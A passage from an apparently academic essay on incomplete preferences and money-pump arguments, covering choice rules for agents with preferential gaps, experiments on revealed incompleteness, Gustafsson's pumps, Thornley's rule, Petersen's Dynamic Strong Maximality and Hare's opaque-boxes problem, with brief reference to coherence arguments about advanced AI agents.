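Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, compare three ways of testing for a gap when an agent has no strict preference between A and B. We can make A slightly better (a sweetening), make it slightly worse, or replace it with a variant that the agent considers exactly as good. For the third test, they imagine a music lover who is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She has no strict preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but she strictly prefers the second concert to the opera. Each test relies on a different part of transitivity to show that the gap lies between A and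 B. With Suzumura consistency alone, the tests show only that there is a gap somewhere among the three options.

Without some such condition, the pattern doesn't show that the agent's preferences are incomplete. An agent could be indifferent between A and B, indifferent between B and A+, and still strictly prefer A+ to A. These preferences are complete and have no cycle of strict preferences, and A+ is a best option. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that a small-improvement argument doesn't establish incompleteness by itself. The 2023 paper *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* similarly objects that the argument works only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness.

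The agent in the coherence argument does have a reason. It strictly prefers A+ to A. If it is also indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, it weakly prefers A to B and B to A+, which completes a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids and that someone could use to take money from the agent. The explanation that posits a gap in the agent's preferences contains no such cycle. Van Hees and colleagues therefore suggest that small amendments may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete, which is the opposite of the usual interpretation.

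### What different rules select

None of these theorems determines what the agent chooses when it has a gap. Suppose the menu in the running example is A+, A and B, with scores (11, 1), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The agent strictly prefers A+ to A and has no other strict preferences.

| Rule | Selection from {A+, A, B} | Can the gap show in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option | A+ or B | Yes, if the agent's choices vary |
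| Status-quo rule | A+ if it holds A or A+; B if it holds B | Yes, because the choice depends on what it holds |
| One representative, fixed for good | With summed scores, always A+ (12 against 10 and 10) | No |
| A fresh representative at each choice | A+ or B, depending on the representative | Yes, over repeated choices |
| Random choice among maximal options | A+ half the time, B half the time | Yes, over repeated choices |
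| Best worst-case score | Always A+ (1 against 0 and 0) | No |

Economists often define rational choice as taking an option that the agent weakly prefers to every alternative. This menu has no such option, so an agent that followed the definition literally couldn't choose. Allowing the agent to take any maximal option avoids the problem, but then we can predict only that it won't take A. As Bradley observes, preferences can explain why an agent didn't make certain choices, but usually not why it made a particular one.

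Bewley's answer was inertia, or the status-quo rule: give up what you have only for something you strictly prefer. The agent that failed Wentworth and Lorell's test followed this rule whenever it held something. What such an agent does depends on where it starts, even when the menu is the same, and the rule gives no guidance to an agent that holds none of the options. (What happens when such an agent faces several offers in a row is a matter for the next section.)

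An agent with a fixed representative always chooses as if it had complete preferences, but its incomplete preferences don't determine which representative it uses. If it uses the summed scores, it takes A+, whereas with a representative that favoured B-type options it would always take B.

An agent that picks a new representative each time may take A+ today and B tomorrow, and how often it takes each depends on how it picks. If it draws at random from the ten completions without ties, it takes A+ nine times out of ten, because only one of them ranks B above A+. If it tosses a coin to choose between the example's two functions, it takes each option half the time, like the agent that chooses at random between A+ and B. Adding a dollar to A+ makes no difference to the agent that chooses at random, and this insensitivity reveals the gap. That agent randomises only over maximal options. If it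 drew from the whole menu, it would take A a third of the time.

The worst-case rule scores each option by its lowest number and picks the option with the highest score. A and B both get 0, and A+ gets 1. The agent therefore treats A and B as equally good and always takes A+ over B, so it responds to a sweetening as an indifferent agent would. The rule has in effect completed the agent's preferences over these options. But once lotteries are available, no expected utility function matches those preferences. A coin toss between A and B scores (5, 5), so its worst case is 5. The agent violates independence because it strictly prefers the toss to both A and B, even though it rates them equally.

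The worst-case rule also uses information that isn't in the preferences. If we add 100 points to every score on the first function, the preferences stay the same, by the uniqueness theorem. But A+ now scores (111, 1) and B scores (100, 10), so the rule selects B. To apply the rule, we need a way to compare a point on one function with a point on the other.

The comparison is easier when the gap comes from beliefs, because there is only one utility function. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give such an agent two preference relations. The "objective" relation contains the preferences the agent could convince others are right, and it follows Bewley's unanimity rule. The "subjective" relation contains the preferences nobody could convince the agent are wrong, and it is complete and follows the worst-case rule. The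 paper compares the first to criminal law, where a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to civil law, where a court has to find for one party or the other.

In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) lets the gaps in an agent's preferences depend on the stakes. Someone who has seen nine black balls in fifteen draws from an urn might accept a small bet on black but have no settled preference about a bet 100,000 times larger. If they have to decide, they could use only the beliefs they hold with enough confidence for a decision that important, or they could follow their hunches. Hill illustrates the first strategy with a government that bases its climate policy only on full scientific certainties, and the second with an entrepreneur who goes with a gut feeling. Both strategies complete the agent's preferences, but they can lead to different choices.

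People sometimes choose between two options based on a third, irrelevant one. If an experimenter adds A−, a slightly worse version of A, to a choice between A and B, more people choose A. Van Hees and colleagues trace this "decoy effect" to a 1982 experiment and note the large literature that followed. A fixed representative can't explain the effect, because adding A− doesn't change its scores for A and B.

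### Looking for gaps in people

To find out whether people's preferences have gaps, an experimenter has to tell a gap from indifference. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, did this with what amounts to a series of sweetenings. Participants chose between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if the ball drawn was their chosen colour. Nobody in the room knew the mix in Urn B. Urn A had a known mix, which changed by five balls at a time over 21 decisions, from all red to all black. For each decision, participants could also say they were indifferent and have a fair random device choose the urn.

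Suppose someone who has picked red as their winning colour is indifferent between Urn B and an Urn A with 45 red balls. If Urn A had 50 red balls instead, they should strictly prefer it. Someone with a single estimate of their chances with Urn B should therefore choose the indifference option at most once. Someone who thinks those chances lie between 33 and 47 per cent might choose it when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45 red balls.

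The experiment had 55 participants, and the analysis excluded those who made plainly bad choices at the ends of the scale, such as choosing a zero chance of winning over an unknown chance. Of the remaining 35, 23 per cent never chose the indifference option, 29 per cent chose it once and 48 per cent chose it at least twice. Most of those who chose it repeatedly did so in consecutive decisions, as one would expect if they can't compare a certain range of mixes with Urn B.

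Cettolin and Riedl then tested two other explanations for repeated choices of the indifference option. To test whether people make mistakes when two options are close in value, they ran a second experiment that replaced Urn B with a certain €7.50, and 90 per cent of participants chose the indifference option at most once. To test whether people fail to notice small changes in probability, they estimated each participant's sensitivity from a separate set of 33 lotteries. Only 3 of the 17 people who had chosen the option repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices. In a third experiment they raised the prize for Urn B to €20. If people have a range of estimates, the mixes that they can't compare with Urn B should shift towards better odds for Urn A, and they did. The range of these mixes should also get wider. Participants chose the indifference option 2.6 times on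 average instead of 2.1, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The harder problem is that some people with complete preferences may still choose the indifference option several times because they like leaving a decision to chance. The published version of the study, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, adds an experiment to separate this taste for randomising from incomplete preferences. Among the participants who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third behaved as if they had a taste for randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The share of all participants with clear evidence of incomplete preferences therefore falls from about half to about a quarter. The study also ruled out intransitive indifference under risk and certainty, which is relevant to the alternative that van Hees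 and colleagues describe.

Nielsen and Rigotti used a different method in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, estimating participants' preferences from how they ranked lotteries. Each participant's payment depended on what the estimates predicted they would choose in questions they never faced, which gave them a reason to report their preferences accurately. About 40 per cent of participants expressed some incompleteness, though not often. Incompleteness was similar among people with precise and imprecise beliefs, and it also occurred when the probabilities were known. This suggests that it came more from tastes than from beliefs. If so, a set of utility functions would describe these people better than Bewley's set of probabilities.

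Other experimenters let participants avoid an immediate choice. Cettolin and Riedl describe a 2006 experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which people postponed choices between lotteries and guaranteed sums to a later session, even at a small cost. But someone with complete preferences might also pay to keep their options open. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could choose several items from a menu. At the end, one menu was selected at random. Participants who had chosen every item on it received one at random. Those who had chosen only some could take one of those for free, but had to pay to switch to an item they had left out, which made it costly to leave out an item carelessly.

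These experiments are good evidence that some people have preferential gaps between some options, but the exact shares depend heavily on the method. People may also violate more than one axiom. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both incompleteness and intransitivity in the same choice data, and notes that nobody has tested a standard model of choice under risk or uncertainty that allows both.

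### The behaviourist objection

One could object that none of this matters for behaviour. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, as Bales assumes, then whatever an agent does reveals a preference, even doing nothing. Gilboa and colleagues say that completeness is almost a truism on this reading, and that the usual defence of the axiom is that the agent will eventually make a decision.

A single choice doesn't reveal much about an agent's preferences. Bradley points out that if someone takes a banana when they could have had an apple, we learn that their preferences permitted the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. Gilboa and colleagues note that completeness, read behaviourally, has content, because it requires an agent to make the same choices under the same conditions.

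A behaviourist can accept this and say that an agent whose choices vary is indifferent. But if each choice reveals at least a weak preference, an agent that sometimes takes A over B, sometimes takes B over A+, and always takes A+ over A has preferences that form the kind of cycle Suzumura consistency forbids. Evren mentions a similar point from the economist Michael Mandler, that an indecisive agent's random choices can look intransitive. So the behaviourist avoids gaps by attributing preferences to the agent that seem to make it exploitable, whether or not anyone could exploit it in practice. It seems better to interpret the same choices as revealing a gap. *Ever since Ellsberg* explains how the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok did this systematically in 2006, by weakening the standard consistency condition on choices so that incomplete preferences could rationalise them.

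The behaviourist might instead redescribe the options. For an agent that follows the status-quo rule, keeping the egg could count as a different option from acquiring it. One utility function could then fit the agent's refusals to trade the egg for the album and the album for the egg. But if the behaviourist redescribes the options after each awkward choice, we can no longer use the fit to predict what the agent will do next, which is also the problem with rewarding whatever a policy does.

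The objection is much stronger against an agent that always follows one representative. Its gaps never affect its choices, so its behaviour provides no evidence of them. On Bales's reading, we should probably say that it has no gaps. The same goes for the worst-case agent when it chooses among the five options in the running example. Anyone who wants to build an agent whose gaps affect its behaviour therefore has to specify how it chooses across them.

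## Avoiding dominated outcomes in a known sequence of choices

Yudkowsky's two swaps leave an agent worse off only if it accepts both. To find out which agents would accept both, we need to test specific choice rules in specific decision trees. The simplest trees have no chance events, and the agent knows the whole tree before it starts. Each plan then has one certain outcome, so the agent's strict preferences over outcomes determine which plans are dominated.

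The test is fair only if the agent knows the decision tree. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, makes this a condition of any convincing money pump, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. In a similar case from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent believes that no further choice would follow if it swapped A for B, so it keeps A, and then it learns that B would have led to A+. It could have done better, but an agent that was indifferent between A and B could easily have made the same mistake.

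### Two small trees

In both trees the agent starts with A, the egg, and makes at most two decisions.

- **Souring:** the agent can keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or swap it for A−.
- **Sweetening:** the agent can keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or swap it for A+.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the souring tree in 1997. In both trees, the agent has a gap between the two items in every swap, so its preferences never determine whether it should swap. The souring tree consists of Yudkowsky's two swaps, and the dominated plan is to accept both. In the sweetening tree, the dominated plan is to keep A, because two swaps would have led to A+. So the agent can't avoid the dominated plan in both trees by always refusing trades or by always accepting them.

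Suppose the agent treats each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. Decision theorists call this myopic choice. The table lists what a myopic agent can end up with under four rules, with dominated results in bold.

| Rule, applied to one offer at a time | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | A, B or **A−** | **A**, B or A+ |
| Draw one of the two functions afresh each time | A, B or **A−** | **A**, B or A+ |
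| Status-quo rule | A | **A** |
| Maximise the first function every time | A | **A** |

The coin-tossing agent gets a dominated result half the time in the sweetening tree, compared with a quarter of the time in the souring tree, because a single refusal in the sweetening tree is enough to produce one.

Drawing a new representative at each step is no better. In the souring tree, the second function assigns 10 to B and 0 to A, so an agent that draws it first swaps A for B. If the agent then draws the first function, which assigns 9 to A− and 0 to B, it swaps B for A−. Each choice maximises a utility function that is consistent with all the agent's strict preferences, yet the agent ends up with A−, which both functions rank below A.

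An agent that follows the status-quo rule never swaps A for B, so it avoids the dominated outcome in the souring tree, but for the same reason it never gets A+ in the sweetening tree. Wentworth suggested this rule for agents with incomplete preferences, and Thornley pointed out the problem. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent foresees that if it held B, it would refuse to swap it for A+, which it does not strictly prefer to B. It therefore treats the first decision as a choice between A and B, and keeps A.

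The last row of the table shows that an agent can miss A+ in the sweetening tree because it is short-sighted rather than because its preferences have gaps. An agent that always maximises the first function behaves as if its preferences were complete. If it doesn't look ahead, it still keeps A, because it compares only A at 10 with B at 0. If it looks ahead, it sees that two swaps lead to A+, at 11, and makes both.

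Looking ahead also helps the agent that draws fresh representatives, but only in the sweetening tree. Both functions rank A+ above A, so the agent never aims for A. In the souring tree, it can still set out for B under the second function and then switch to A− under the first function, because it makes each choice without regard to the previous one.

### Losses that preferences compel and losses they permit

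Gustafsson opens his book with a man whose preferences lead him through a series of trades that leaves him worse off. In 1955 a university offers him a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes he has his original contract and $60 less.

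This version works only if he doesn't know the later offers in advance. If he knows all three, he can use backward induction, predicting his later choices and taking them into account now. He would accept the third change, so accepting the second would in effect return him to the full professorship with less money. He prefers to stop as an assistant professor, so he declines the second change and ends up with something he likes better than his first offer.

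Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks the professor to pay to keep the full professorship without further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange it for the associate professorship, and if he refuses that, for the assistant one. He would accept the last offer. Knowing this, he would accept the second, because he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one. So at the start he is choosing between the associate professorship and the full professorship minus the payment. If the payment is small enough, he prefers the latter, so he pays for something he could have kept by refusing every offer.

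The agent's strict preferences determine its choice at every step of this pump, so it is a forcing money pump. A pump is non-forcing if going along with it is never irrational but is optional at some step. The souring tree is non-forcing because the agent could just as well refuse either swap. Gustafsson notes that the souring tree would be a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might end up only giving the agent B in exchange for A.

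Petersen uses the distinction to set two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Opportunism is the standard that matters for the coherence argument, because an agent that merely happens to end up with A− has still followed a dominated strategy.

Petersen's Proposition 1 concerns the weaker standard. It proves that agents are unexploitable when outcomes are certain, even if they are myopic, provided that their preferences are Suzumura consistent and they use strong maximality. This is Bradley's rule, which excludes dispreferred options and any options linked to them by indifference. A pump that compelled these agents to lose would need a cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict preference in it, which Suzumura consistency rules out.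 If the pump includes a choice where the rule permits several options, nothing compels the agent to continue.

### Gustafsson's case against a permitted loss

So a defender of completeness who relies on the souring tree has to explain what is wrong with a loss that the agent's preferences permit but don't require. Gustafsson begins with the principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. An agent that swaps twice in the souring tree does that. But neither swap goes against its preferences, so he needs further principles to identify the mistake.

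- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. He calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to do.

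Suppose an agent with otherwise rational preferences swaps A for B and then B for A−. One of the swaps must be irrational. The second is not, because the agent has no preference between B and A− and, given separability, A no longer counts. So the mistake was to give up A. Whether giving up A is rational can't depend on what the agent does next, so it would be a mistake even if the agent stopped at B. Gustafsson adds that this fits what the agent would regret, since an agent left with A− has reason to regret turning down A but not B.

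If he is right, an agent with a gap should keep A, and it then loses nothing in the souring tree. The argument so far gives such agents a reason to be careful, and they can be. Gustafsson next builds a pump that exploits their caution.

He makes the idea of care precise with a cautious form of backward induction. An option's possible results are those the agent could reach through later choices that aren't irrational. The agent must not choose one option over another if some possible result of the first is worse than some possible result of the second, and no possible result of the second is worse than any possible result of the first. This rule works well in the sweetening tree. Refusing the first swap leaves the agent with A, while accepting it might lead to A+ and can't lead to anything worse than A, so the agent accepts.

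For the new pump, let A−− be the egg with two dollars less, at (8, −2), and let B− be the album with one dollar less, at (−1, 9). The gaps between egg and album remain after these deductions. The agent starts with A and faces up to four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ends with A− | It goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | It ends with A−− | It goes to offer 3 |
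| 3 | It ends with B | It goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | It ends with B− | It keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it has a gap between A and B−, so it might choose either. It would accept B at offer 3, because refusing might lead to B−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. At offer 2 it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and it might choose either. It accepts A− at offer 1, because refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−. It has then paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept by refusing every offer.

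Caution determines the agent's choice at the first offer, so this pump is forcing. If the gaps also persist under other small differences in money, one can add earlier offers with gradually larger payments, until the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid further offers.

To conclude that rationality requires completeness, Gustafsson must also assume that the tree is possible, and that if a gap survives small deductions on one side, it also survives them on the other, which is how he gets B−. His last assumption is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation. He defends this by arguing that whether you are rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. Given this assumption, it doesn't matter how likely an agent is to meet such a tree, whereas a prediction about advanced agents depends on which trees they meet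 and how they choose.

The argument depends mostly on separability. At offer 4, the agent has already turned down B. If it would never take B− after turning down B, it would keep A, so it could refuse B without risking B−. Similarly, an agent that would never take A−− after turning down A− can refuse A− without risking A−−. It can refuse the first two offers and end up with A or B.

This also explains how Gustafsson's pump can be forcing even though Petersen has proved that no forcing pump works on his myopic agents. A myopic agent refuses A− because it strictly prefers the A it is holding, and then refuses A−− too. It might later end up with B−, but nothing compels it to. Gustafsson's pump is forcing because the agent looks ahead cautiously as well as having gaps, and an agent with gaps need not look ahead that way.

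### Thornley's rule and the Caprice Rule

Thornley's rule forbids an agent from choosing any option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the souring tree, an agent that gives up A for B must therefore keep B, though it is free to keep A in the first place.

Thornley shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its later choices. If the rule did require this, it would only replace one kind of loss with another.

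1. Because it looked ahead, the agent would not have come this far if it strictly preferred T to both X and Y.
2. Suppose it strictly prefers T to X, so the rule requires it to choose Y.
3. This would go against a strict preference only if the agent strictly preferred X to Y.
4. But then it would strictly prefer T to X and X to Y, and so, by transitivity, T to Y.
5. It would therefore strictly prefer T to both, which contradicts the first step.

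The argument extends to trees with more outcomes, but it requires the agent to look ahead. An agent that swapped A for B without doing so might then have to exchange B for either A− or A−−, and the rule would forbid both.

The rule doesn't fully cover the sweetening tree. An agent that keeps A there hasn't turned down A+, at least in the ordinary sense, because nobody has offered it. Thornley later added a forward-looking counterpart, that an agent won't settle for something if it will be able to get something it strictly prefers. The Caprice Rule implies both. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent discards a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result with at least as much utility on all of the agent's utility functions and more on at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest. In the souring tree it ends up with A or B, and in the sweetening tree with B or A+.

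This works in any finite tree without chance because an agent moving through a known tree loses options but never gains any. Suppose it picks a plan that ends in X, and no plan available at the start ends in anything it strictly prefers to X. Nothing it strictly prefers to X can become available later, so it can carry out the whole plan without acting against a strict preference. At least one such plan always exists, because a finite set of outcomes with no cycle of strict preferences must contain one to which the agent strictly prefers no other.

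Comparing whole plans also works in another of Gustafsson's trees, where the agent first chooses between two branches. The first branch offers A− or B, and the second offers B− or A. On either branch, the agent might end up with a soured item when it could have had the unsoured one, and caution doesn't help because the risk is the same on both. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule discards the dominated plans, so it either takes the first branch and chooses B or takes the second and chooses A.

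### Changing plans along the way

An agent that picks a good plan at the start may reconsider it halfway. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling this.

- A **naive** agent looks at all the plans still available at each point, picks one it finds acceptable, and starts on it. It doesn't ask whether it will later abandon the plan.
- A **sophisticated** agent predicts what it would choose later and rules out plans it wouldn't carry out. Backward induction is the usual method.
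- A **resolute** agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. On some accounts it does so even where this means choosing against its preferences at the time.

Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in 1990, and Petersen notes that AI alignment researchers discuss an informal version of it under the name "updatelessness".

A naive agent that uses strong maximality can end up with a dominated result in the souring tree, even if it follows its rule at both choice points. The running example's preferences are transitive, so the rule permits exactly the maximal options, which at the start are A and B. If the agent sets off for B, it chooses again after the swap, when only B and A− are left. It strictly prefers neither to the other, so it may take the dominated option, A−, whereas a resolute agent would have stopped at B.

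Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, is meant to give the agent this protection without binding it to a plan. Under DSM a plan is permissible at some point in the tree if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point;
- no rival plan that also meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

After the first swap, B and A− both meet the first condition. But A− fails the second, because it was not acceptable at the start, when the agent could still have had A. B was acceptable then, so the agent keeps it. Since the agent never strictly preferred B to A−, the choice has to depend on which plans were acceptable while A was still available.

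Proposition 2 is that a naive agent using DSM never has to revise its judgement of a plan when outcomes are certain. If it accepts a plan now, it will accept the rest of the plan later, and if it accepts some continuation later, it would have accepted the whole plan earlier. The agent can therefore reach all the strongly maximal results in the tree and no others, which makes it opportunistic. Petersen remarks that this is unsurprising under certainty, and his less obvious results, on trees with chance, are covered in the next section. The proposition also shows that the agent gives up little freedom. In the souring tree it may still end up with either A or B, whereas Gustafsson's cautious agent always keeps A.

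Sophisticated agents use backward induction, which requires a definite prediction of their choice at each point, and an agent with a gap may not have one. In 1995, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that wherever several options are acceptable, the agent should split the problem into separate versions, one for each option it might choose. It then solves each version and picks its favourite solution. In one version of the souring tree, the agent would keep B after the first swap, so it can plan for either A or B. In the other, it would go on to swap B for A−, so it keeps A. The agent can therefore plan to end up with A or B, but not with A−.

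Even so, according to Petersen's Proposition 4, splitting combined with strong maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism. He attributes this to backward induction comparing options locally and to strong maximality violating Set Expansion. Set Expansion requires that if two options are both acceptable on a small menu and one is still acceptable on a larger menu, the other is too. The souring tree shows why agents with gaps violate it. The agent may choose either option from {B, A−}, but adding A to the menu makes A− unacceptable while B remains acceptable. Bradley thinks this is right, since a new option can be better than one of the old ones without being comparable to the other. But an agent that solves the problem afresh after the first swap considers only the small menu, so it may take A−.

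Replacing strong maximality with DSM solves this problem (Proposition 5). When outcomes are certain, a Suzumura consistent agent that uses DSM and backward induction with splitting always reaches a strongly maximal result. DSM differs from strong maximality only in taking account of how plans compared earlier, so this information accounts for the difference between Propositions 4 and 5. Resolute agents don't need it because, by construction, they never carry out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view. Petersen gives no separate proof for them.

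### Letting the past decide

Thornley's rule and DSM conflict with separability. Suppose two agents with the same preferences face the same choice between B and A−. One gave up A to get there, and the other has only ever held B. The first must keep B, while the second may choose either, even though neither can still get A.

Gustafsson regards A as a sunk cost at this point. He considers whether the agent could justify keeping B by forward induction, which means reasoning on the assumption that its earlier choices were rational. On that assumption, the agent should keep B, because giving up A was rational only if it didn't go on to take A−. He replies that this doesn't explain why the agent should now care whether its earlier choice was rational. He also doubts that a rule about whole sequences could guide an agent in practice, because an agent makes only one choice at a time.

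Gustafsson applies the same reasoning to an agent that is certain, before giving up A, that it always settles such choices in favour of B. He holds that his argument still applies, even though the first swap seems safe for this agent, because the argument makes no assumptions about what the agent expects to choose. He grants that the argument would fail if having a tie-breaking rule made it irrational to depart from the rule, but that would again contradict separability, which he defends at the end of the book.

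The comparison with sunk costs seems to me too quick by half, or at least it leaves out what makes sunk costs a mistake.

An agent that keeps B because it once had A gives up nothing it prefers, since it has a gap between B and A−. This differs from sitting through a bad film because you paid for the ticket, which means giving up an evening you would have preferred. Petersen therefore describes DSM's second condition as a partial tie-breaker, because the past affects the agent's choice only when its preferences don't settle it.

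The same point distinguishes these agents from a resolute agent with cyclic preferences. To keep his full professorship for free, Gustafsson's professor would have to refuse the assistant professorship at the last offer, although he strictly prefers it. It is reasonable to ask why he would stick to his plan at that point. The agent in the souring tree, by contrast, only has to refuse A−, which it doesn't prefer to B.

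A defender of separability could answer that the lack of a reason against keeping B isn't a reason for keeping it. That is correct, but the agent has no reason to take A− either, and it has to choose somehow. If it may decide by tossing a coin, which has nothing to do with what it values, it is hard to see why it may not decide by consulting its history, which at least helps it avoid a result it disprefers to one it could have had.

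One could also try to restore separability by redescribing the outcomes, so that the agent strictly prefers B to "A− when it could have kept A". Gustafsson rejects this because he counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational not to be indifferent between them, and he argues that a missed chance to keep A doesn't make outcomes different in this sense. Thornley's rule doesn't need the redescription, because the rule itself takes the agent's history into account, so A− can be the same outcome however the agent reaches it. Critics have asked whether following such a rule amounts to having new preferences, which depends on what we want a utility function to represent.

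Defenders of the coherence argument can rely on separability only if they show that advanced agents will ignore options they have turned down. In known decision trees without chance events, an agent that keeps a record of those options, or sticks to an undominated plan, avoids every dominated result without acting against any strict preference. A developer could therefore prevent such losses without completing the agent's preferences.

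## Judging dominance when outcomes are uncertain

When a decision tree contains chance events, a plan leads to a lottery instead of a single outcome. We can call a plan dominated if the agent strictly disprefers its lottery to the lottery of another available plan. But an agent's preferences between the egg and the album don't determine how it ranks lotteries over them. An agent with hardly any preferences between lotteries could hardly ever pursue a dominated strategy, and a defender of the coherence argument could fairly object that it avoided them only because of how we defined dominance. So we need to decide which lotteries an agent must disprefer to which others.

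### Four ways for one lottery to beat another

Suppose the outcomes of two lotteries, G and H, depend on the same states of the world, each of which has a positive probability. There are at least four criteria by which G might beat H.

- **Statewise dominance:** in every state the agent weakly prefers G's outcome to H's, and in at least one state it strictly prefers it.
- **Statewise pseudodominance:** in no state does the agent strictly prefer H's outcome, and in at least one state it strictly prefers G's. In the other states there may be a gap. (The name is Thornley's.)
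- **Stochastic dominance:** for every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to yield something the agent weakly prefers to X, and for some X it is more likely.
- **Agreement of all expected utilities:** every utility function in the agent's set gives G at least as high an expected utility as H, and at least one gives it a higher one.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) uses money to show how stochastic dominance differs from a state-by-state comparison. One gamble pays $4 if a coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails. The other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first gamble isn't better in every state, because it pays less on tails. But anyone who likes money should choose it, because it offers even chances of $4 and $2 while the other offers even chances of $3 and $1, and it doesn't matter which side of the coin each prize goes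 with.

The table applies the criteria to the running example, including the earlier option C, which scores (4, 4). Every lottery depends on one fair coin, and the outcome for heads is listed first.

| Does G beat H? | Statewise dominance | Pseudodominance | Stochastic dominance | All expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: A+ or B+; H: A or B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G: A+ or B+; H: B or A | No | No | Yes | Yes |
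| G: A+ either way; H: A or B | No | Yes | No | No |
| G: A or B; H: C either way | No | No | No | Yes |

Statewise dominance is the least controversial criterion. Whenever it holds, the other three hold too, but each of them can hold without it, so two people using different criteria can disagree about whether the same plan is dominated.

Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the usual formulation of stochastic dominance is wrong when the values of outcomes are incommensurable. Suppose we add an outcome T that scores (11, 11) and a disaster Z that scores (−100, −100), then compare a coin toss between T and Z with a coin toss between A and B. Each toss has a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as A, and a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as B. Both are certain to yield something at least as good as Z, and only the first has any chance of T. The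 definition above therefore requires the agent to prefer the first toss, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of disaster and the second has none.

We can repair the definition by requiring G to be at least as likely as H to land in each upper set. Mosler and Scarsini's *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* defines an upper set as one that contains every outcome ranked above any of its members. The disaster gamble then no longer dominates the toss between A and B, because the toss is certain to land in the set of outcomes at least as good as A or at least as good as B, and the disaster gamble has only a 50 per cent chance. If G stochastically dominates H under the repaired definition, all the agent's utility functions give G at least as high an expected utility as H. The original and repaired definitions give the same answers in the table and in the examples below.

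### The opaque boxes

The second row of the table is a version of a problem Hare raised in 2010. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two opaque boxes will hold A and which will hold B. They toss it again to choose a box for an extra dollar, and you see the dollar go into the right-hand box. You may take either box. The right-hand box holds A+ or B+ with equal probability, so its expected scores are (6, 6). The left-hand box holds A or B with equal probability, so its expected scores are (5, 5). But the boxes hold either A+ and B or B+ and A, and in both cases there is a gap between their contents.

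Hare gave arguments for and against the claim that you must take the dollar. The argument against is that you would have no preference between the boxes if you could look inside them, and it seems permissible to adopt the attitude that you know you would have with full information. Hare calls this view deferentialism. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates it with rescues. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one particular person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. According to deferentialism, you may still have no preference when you don't know which person is in which situation.

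The argument for taking the right-hand box is that it gets you a dollar, and you know of nothing that counts in favour of the left. Hare also compared the choice to a simpler one, in which a single box holds A or B and you can take it with or without a dollar. Obviously you should take the dollar. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before, so if those are all that matter, you should take the right-hand box too. Hare leaned towards this answer and a theory he called prospectism, which permits an option if and only if it maximises expected utility under some completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the left-hand box doesn't maximise expected utility under any of them.

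In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject prospectism because it conflicts with Competitiveness, the principle that you may always choose a competitive action. An action is competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Choosing either box is competitive. In the one-box game, leaving the dollar is not competitive, because you do worse whatever the box holds.

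They also object to the appeal to the dollar, because an extra dollar makes an outcome better only if other things are equal, and here they aren't. In their example, your house has burnt down and a charity offers you one of two boxes. Voucher A is for a shop that sells suits, and voucher B is for one that sells casual clothes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Voucher A, a suit and a dollar | Voucher B and a dollar |
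| Left-hand box | Voucher B and a suit | Voucher A |

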